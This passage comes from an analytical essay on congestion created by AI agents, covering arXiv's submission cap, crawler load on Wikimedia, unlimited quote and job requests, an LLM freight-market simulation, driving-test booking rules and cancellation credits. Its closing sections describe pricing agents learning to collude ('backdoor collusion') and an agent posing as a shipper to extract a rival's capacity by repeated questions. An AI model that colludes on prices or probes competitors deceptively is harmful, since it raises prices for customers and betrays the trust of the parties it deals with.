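The total can keep rising because the cap limits papers per submitter, not the number of submitters. About 21,100 people submitting two papers each would produce October's total. Suppose 950 people submit one paper each in a month and another 50 submit six each, for a total of 1,250. A cap of two cuts the total to 1,050. But if each of those 50 has two co-authors who submit two papers apiece, the total returns to 1,250 and the moderators have as much work as before.

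According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's submission cap, the cap counts only the person who submits a paper, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Co-authors can therefore submit more papers by taking turns, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do. Counting every author would prevent this, but then one prolific co-author could use up a junior researcher's allowance.

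Inventing arXiv submitters is harder than recruiting co-authors. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, where an institutional email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). A company with a thousand agents can't quickly turn them into a thousand arXiv submitters, as it could with internet addresses. arXiv can therefore count the separate parties making demands on it much more accurately than an anonymous website can.

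The main argument for the cap is about delay. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so other authors' papers can wait days or weeks (Gault, 2026). The delay is an external cost like the one in the queue example, with moderators in place of a server.

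Avasthi replies that if a small group causes the problem, arXiv should act against that group. The cap instead restricts a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work and a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. The student has the stronger complaint, because the lab can usually have another co-author submit the third paper. A student who submitted nothing in September also gets no extra allowance in October.

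Avasthi also objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the hours that volunteers can spare. She would rather have software check papers and give faster treatment to those that link to their data, code and records of how the work was done. She argues that researchers produce these records anyway, and that faking them convincingly for many empty papers would be hard. She may be too optimistic about what AI agents will be able to fake, but her proposal would at least reward something that correlates with real work.

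arXiv has tried narrower measures. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-written material with clear signs that nobody checked it. Experts welcomed this but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Finding the evidence takes expert attention, which is exactly what arXiv lacks. Counting to two doesn't, and this is the best argument for the cap as a temporary measure.

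The treatment of failed submissions is more carefully designed. According to Avasthi, a rejected paper counts against the allowance because it has taken moderators' time, but a paper that its author withdraws before arXiv announces it doesn't count. An author who has second thoughts therefore gets something back for withdrawing, as an airline does for releasing a slot. Avasthi sees this as pressure to self-censor. The rule probably both rewards withdrawal and encourages self-censorship, since an author can't know in advance whether a moderator would accept an unusual paper.

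### Which air traffic rules fit

Ration-by-schedule needs a timetable that users published before the shortage. No such timetable exists for web requests, because an agent often chooses its next page only after reading the previous one. An operator could ration by past use instead, but the largest shares would go to the scrapers that caused the overload.

Rewarding agents for releasing slots would also do little here. Suppose a server handles 200 requests a second, taking five milliseconds for each. If an agent decides not to send a request, the server handles the next one in the queue. No reserved slot goes empty, and a message announcing the decision could take as long to process as the request.

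Shared forecasts are more promising. An operator could publish the load it expects for each hour, and agents with flexible work could wait for a quiet hour. But as the road experiment showed, agents that receive the same message may all respond the same way. If a server tells 600 agents to come back in a minute, they may all return at once. It could instead spread their waiting times evenly over ten minutes, so that one returns each second. This requires the agents to comply, but not to share private information.

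Forecasts can't account for sudden news. When the Catholic Church announced the election of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, many readers opened the same Wikipedia article while editors were changing it, so the stored copies kept going out of date. A live notice asking automated visitors to postpone their work would be more useful then than a forecast.

Advance booking suits bulk downloads because they are large, can usually wait and come from comparatively few organisations. Wikimedia has long offered Wikipedia's text as complete files. But when Mueller and colleagues' article appeared, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that Wikimedia had not published a complete copy of the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons, its media library, for over a decade. At about the same time, Wikimedia told crawlers to keep media downloads below 25 megabits a second. If the files average four megabytes, copying the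 collection within that limit would take a crawler almost six years.

Offering such a crawler a booked overnight transfer at a much higher speed would give it a reason to identify itself. The operator could then handle faults and cancelled transfers with the same air traffic rules used for cluster reservations.

Bookings wouldn't attract everyone. In the same discussion, Birgit Müller of Wikimedia answered that crawlers were also scraping material the foundation already offered in bulk, and that companies probably prefer one tool that works on every site. To attract them, a booking would have to offer something that scraping doesn't, such as higher speed or protection from blocking. An agent that needs this morning's version of an article would still have to load the live page.

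## Markets where agents search and bid

In most markets, buyers pay for what they buy but not for making inquiries, so a market can have sensible prices and still be congested with requests. A contractor may spend an hour on a quote for someone who has also asked 19 competitors. Recruiters' attention, interviews and restaurant reservations are also scarce and often free to request.

Suppose 50 buyers each need one job done, and any of 20 sellers can do it. If every buyer's agent asks every seller for a quote, the sellers handle 1,000 requests to make 50 sales. Limiting each agent to three requests reduces the total to 150.

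The right limit depends on what the extra quotes are worth. Suppose sellers' costs for each job are spread evenly between $100 and $200, each seller quotes its cost, and preparing a quote costs a seller $2.

| Quotes per buyer | Total requests | Average lowest quote | Cost of preparing quotes, per buyer | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | $125.00 | $6 | $131.00 |
| 6 | 300 | $114.29 | $12 | $126.29 |
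| 20 | 1,000 | $104.76 | $40 | $144.76 |

Asking for six quotes is best here, and even a limit of three is better than no limit. But an agent that pays nothing for quotes asks all 20 sellers, because even the last quote lowers the price it pays by 24 cents on average. Preparing that quote costs the seller $2. People rarely asked this many sellers because asking took up their own time.

Airlines already have this problem with fare searches. OAG (2026), an aviation data company, estimates that the industry handles 10,000 to 20,000 searches for every ticket sold. The figure was 100 to 200 in the early days of online booking, and OAG expects about 200,000 as AI agents take over, according to PhocusWire. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes a traveller who wanted one ticket and used Claude Code to collect 881,076 fare options from Etihad's website, though this probably took far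 fewer searches because one search can return many fares. Airlines often have to check live prices and availability to answer a search, which costs money, and Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* notes that too many searches can slow responses.

### What economists expect

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make markets more efficient by cutting the cost of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. Because an agent costs little to run, it can carry on many negotiations at once and start them early, such as bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. Each principal has good reason to want this, but the other side has to answer all those agents. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect platforms to limit or charge for some actions that are now free.

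*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) leaves open whether congestion could cancel out the gains from easier search. It also describes a model by Annie Liang in which imperfect AI copies of people search for partners among an unlimited number of other copies. When enough different traits matter, people in the model do better by meeting just two candidates themselves, so extra search helps little if the agent misjudges what its principal wants.

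Experiments with language models also suggest that more options can make the result worse. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals from restaurants' agents. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them. Newer models may choose better, but a model that handles long lists well could also send more requests.

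### Applications and job posts

Hiring shows what happens when requests take little effort to write. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog, quotes a Business Insider article by Aki Ito, which reports that the average opening at companies using Greenhouse's hiring software drew 242 applications in one quarter, nearly three times as many as in 2017. Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said that AI lets candidates apply without first checking whether they are eligible. The recruiters responded by relying more on automated filters.

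Limits on applications can prevent such a flood. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some workers a tool that writes a cover letter with one click. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by about half, and employers paid more attention to work history, which may favour established workers over newcomers. But the researchers saw no large increase in applications. They suggest this may be because Freelancer.com allows only six bids a month on its free plan and 50 or 100 on its two cheapest paid plans.

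Employers can waste applicants' time too. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) found that employers offered an AI-written first draft were 19 percent more likely to post a job, but the number of matches didn't rise. Many of the additional posts came from employers less serious about hiring. Wiles has suggested charging employers 10 cents or a dollar, according to MIT Sloan.

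The best evidence for a limit comes from a field experiment in an online labour market, reported in *Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024). Some jobs had a soft cap on the number of applicants, which employers could lift with a single click. Applications to those jobs fell by 11 percent, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. Although a click takes little effort, it was enough to separate employers who wanted more applicants from those who didn't. An employer's AI agent might click every time, so a cap for agents would probably need a real charge for lifting it.

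A limit can also make a request more informative. Greenhouse lets applicants mark one application a month as their "Dream Job", and employers have been five times as likely to hire these applicants as others. Some of that difference must come from people choosing jobs that suit them. Even an agent that can send a thousand applications gets only one mark a month, so the mark can still show which job the applicant wants most.

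### Fifty shippers and twenty carriers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which language models choose carriers for shippers. Each of 50 shippers had one load to send per day for 30 days. The 20 carriers together had room for 30 percent more than expected demand. Each shipper's agent saw a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, and ranked three. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room. If all three were full, nobody carried it and the shipper bore a delay cost.

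Each carrier's price depended on how demand compared with its capacity. If a carrier with room for 40 tons received requests for 120, its price rose by 20 percent for the next day.

On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents running on GPT-5.4-mini ranked the same carrier first, depending on the run. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same favourite when they faced the same carriers. The three most popular carriers together received 79 percent of first choices on average.

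Demand then spread out as full carriers turned loads away and raised their prices. By the end of the month, the top three carriers drew less than half of first choices, compared with 18 percent if agents had chosen at random. But the average price paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units, and the shippers' net gain halved. About one load in ten went unserved, despite the spare capacity. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, demand spread out more slowly but about as widely, so refusals by full carriers evidently mattered more than prices.

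Showing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day worked much better. It cut the top three carriers' final share of first choices from 46 to 29 percent and raised the shippers' average net gain from 0.19 to 0.41. Mixing the three models, fixing the order of the list and showing carriers' popularity had no clear effect. Replacing customer ratings with carriers' true reliability didn't help either, but reliability didn't affect deliveries in this simulation.

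About two-fifths of the shippers' gain came from carriers, mostly through lower prices. The total gain for both sides rose from 0.63 to 0.76, but subtracting the shippers' part shows that the carriers' part fell from 0.44 to 0.35. Ezaki and colleagues write that the shippers' gain was not a transfer from carriers because the total rose, but the rise shows only that it was not entirely a transfer. Carriers might resist disclosing their capacity because of this loss, whereas airlines agreed to share flight data because they got something in return.

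Shorter lists also reduced crowding. With GPT, the top three carriers' share stayed at or below 31 percent when agents saw ten or fewer carriers chosen at random, and reached 43 percent when they saw all 20. With Claude, it stayed at or below 31 percent for every list length. A short random list hides the favourite from many agents, but in a real market it would also hide some good matches.

All 50 agents had nearly the same prompt, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day crowding as a worst case. Agents built by different companies would probably make the same choice less often.

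### Current information and stale information

The capacity figures helped partly because they were updated during the day as carriers filled up, so an agent choosing late could see that the most popular carrier had no room. The agents in the road experiment, by contrast, all chose at once using the previous day's traffic. If a seller tells 50 agents at once that it has room for ten jobs, all 50 may try to book. If the platform instead handles agents one at a time and updates the number after each booking, then once ten jobs are booked, the next agent sees that the seller is full.

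People also respond to information about crowding, though less strongly. In *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) showed job seekers how many people had already applied for each job. This redirected applications to jobs with few applicants, but it also increased the total number of applications. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, an earlier summary of these experiments, reports that applications to jobs with few or no applicants rose by between 0.9 and 6.4 percent. Such information can spread requests more evenly without making anyone send fewer.

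### Rights to ask and rights to book

A limit of three requests per buyer caps the total number of requests but doesn't control which sellers receive them. All 50 agents could still choose the same three sellers, each of which would have to prepare 50 quotes. A right to contact a particular seller on a particular day is closer to a landing slot. If each of the 20 sellers accepts eight requests a day, the market can handle 160 without overwhelming any seller.

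If agents could trade these rights, the rights would go to the buyers who value them most. A buyer who already knows whom to hire could sell its spare requests to a buyer with a complicated job. Freelancer.com sells something similar. A worker there pays $8.95 a month for 100 bids, or about 9 cents each, but can't resell them and may use them on any job.

Trading is risky when the rights are cheap and scarce, as Britain's driving tests show. The average wait for a test had passed 22 weeks by May 2026, and people were using bots to book tests and resell them. *What learner drivers need to know about changes to driving test booking* (The Independent, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office found learners paying up to £500. An auction would remove the resellers' profit, as it would for landing slots, but would also give the earliest tests to the learners who could pay most.

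Since May 12, 2026, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) has allowed only learners to book and manage their own driving tests, according to its *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026). DVSA's *Changes to booking system* (2025) reports that 80 percent of learners who responded to its consultation supported this option, but only 31 percent of driving schools did, since it stops them from booking for pupils. The agency can enforce the rule because every booking needs a driving licence number. It has suspended online booking 1,178 times for licence numbers linked to unusual activity, according to DVSA's *New driving test booking rules*.

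The new rules also ban services that scan the booking system for cancelled tests. These services fill cancelled slots, but their constant searching burdens the system. The agency could fill the same slots without scanning by keeping a waiting list and offering each cancelled test to the next learner who could take it. This would work much like compression in air traffic flow management.

### Credit for cancelling early

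An agent that is unsure of its principal's plans can book tables at three restaurants and cancel two at the last minute. Rewarding early cancellation suits restaurant bookings better than web requests, because a restaurant that hears in time can give the table to someone else.

Suppose an empty table costs a restaurant $40. The restaurant has a 90 percent chance of filling a cancelled table with a week's notice, a 50 percent chance with a day's notice, and no chance once the booking starts. It could take a $40 deposit per table and refund $36, $20 or nothing, depending on when the customer cancels. The customer then pays the expected cost of the cancellation, and pays less by cancelling sooner. An agent that books two extra tables pays $8 if it releases them a week ahead and $40 if it waits until the day before.

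DVSA uses a single refund deadline. Learners get a full refund if they cancel at least ten full working days before the test, according to DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*. North Edinburgh News' *New measure to cut driving test waiting times* (2025) quotes a statement that the longer notice period would encourage learners to change their plans sooner. It probably does, but a learner who realises nine days ahead that they aren't ready can no longer get a full refund, so they have less reason to give up the test. DVSA also allows only two changes per booking, which makes it harder to hold a test date while looking for a better one.

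Slot credit substitution would let customers avoid double bookings. An agent could offer to give up a table on Friday if the restaurant can find one on Saturday, and keep Friday's table otherwise. The agent would then not need to hold both tables while the customer decides.

### When earlier customers have a better claim

Ration-by-schedule suits both reserved computing time and confirmed bookings, such as hotel reservations, because customers made their claims before the shortage.

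Someone requesting a quote or an interview usually has no such claim. Suppose a seller can prepare ten quotes a day and serves last year's customers first. If 12 of them ask every day, a new buyer never gets a quote. First come, first served is open to newcomers but favours whoever has the fastest software. A lottery among requests received within an hour would remove the advantage of speed, but a buyer with ten accounts would get ten chances.

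Sellers also need protection from rules that favour incumbents. In one run of the freight simulation, a highly reliable carrier started with a rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. Because its popular competitors were full, it carried 81 loads during the month and its rating rose to 0.84. If the platform had divided loads by each carrier's past share, this carrier would have received very few.

Speed matters on this side of the market too. The agents that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A platform could counter this by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together.

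A mediator could also replace much of the searching with a single matching procedure. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could rank thousands of options for their principals, which would make deferred acceptance practical in more markets. Fifty buyers would then send 50 rankings instead of 1,000 requests, though their agents would still need enough information about the sellers to rank them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes that such mechanisms come even closer to working as designed with language model agents than with people. It adds that the mechanisms may need stricter guarantees that participants can't gain by lying, presumably because agents are more likely than people to find any lie that would help them.

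### What sellers could learn from shared plans

Collaborative decision making gives every airline a list of its competitors' flights. Similar openness among sellers could help their agents keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from laboratory and real markets that independent pricing algorithms can learn to charge more than the competitive price. They also warn of "backdoor collusion", in which one company supplies competing sellers with agents that are good at keeping prices up.

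Shared data makes such pricing easier to sustain because it exposes anyone who undercuts. Suppose two sellers have costs of $60 per job and both charge $100. They split ten jobs a day, so each earns $200 a day, or $2,000 over ten days. If one cuts its price to $95, it gets all ten jobs and earns $350 a day until its rival notices and cuts its price to $60, after which neither makes a profit. If the rival notices after one day, the first seller earns only $350 in total, so it would have done better to keep charging $100. If the rival takes six days to notice, the first seller earns $2,100, so undercutting pays and customers get a lower price.

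A public display of remaining capacity could shorten that delay even if prices stayed private, because carriers would see a competitor's capacity suddenly start filling faster. The freight simulation couldn't show this danger because its carriers set prices by a fixed formula. Its results support showing capacity to shippers' agents, but they aren't evidence for showing it to other carriers.

A mediator can give each side only the information it needs. It could tell a shipper's agent whether a carrier has room for the shipper's load, and show each carrier only its own bookings. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar approach to sensitive questions, in which both sides commit their agents in advance to a procedure that reveals only relevant answers. A job seeker's agent could then ask about maternity leave without the employer drawing conclusions from the question.

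Yes-or-no answers can leak information. If a carrier has between 0 and 63 tons of room left, a competitor's agent posing as a shipper can find the exact figure with six questions, starting with whether the carrier can take 32 tons. With only three questions, it could narrow the figure to a range of eight tons. A limit on requests therefore protects sellers' data as well as their time.

The mediator still sees everything. Unlike the FAA, which doesn't sell airline tickets, a platform that takes a percentage of each sale can earn more when prices are high. If it also supplies sellers with pricing agents, it could use one seller's data to set another's prices without either seller knowing. Customers would then need an outside auditor to check which data those agents receive.
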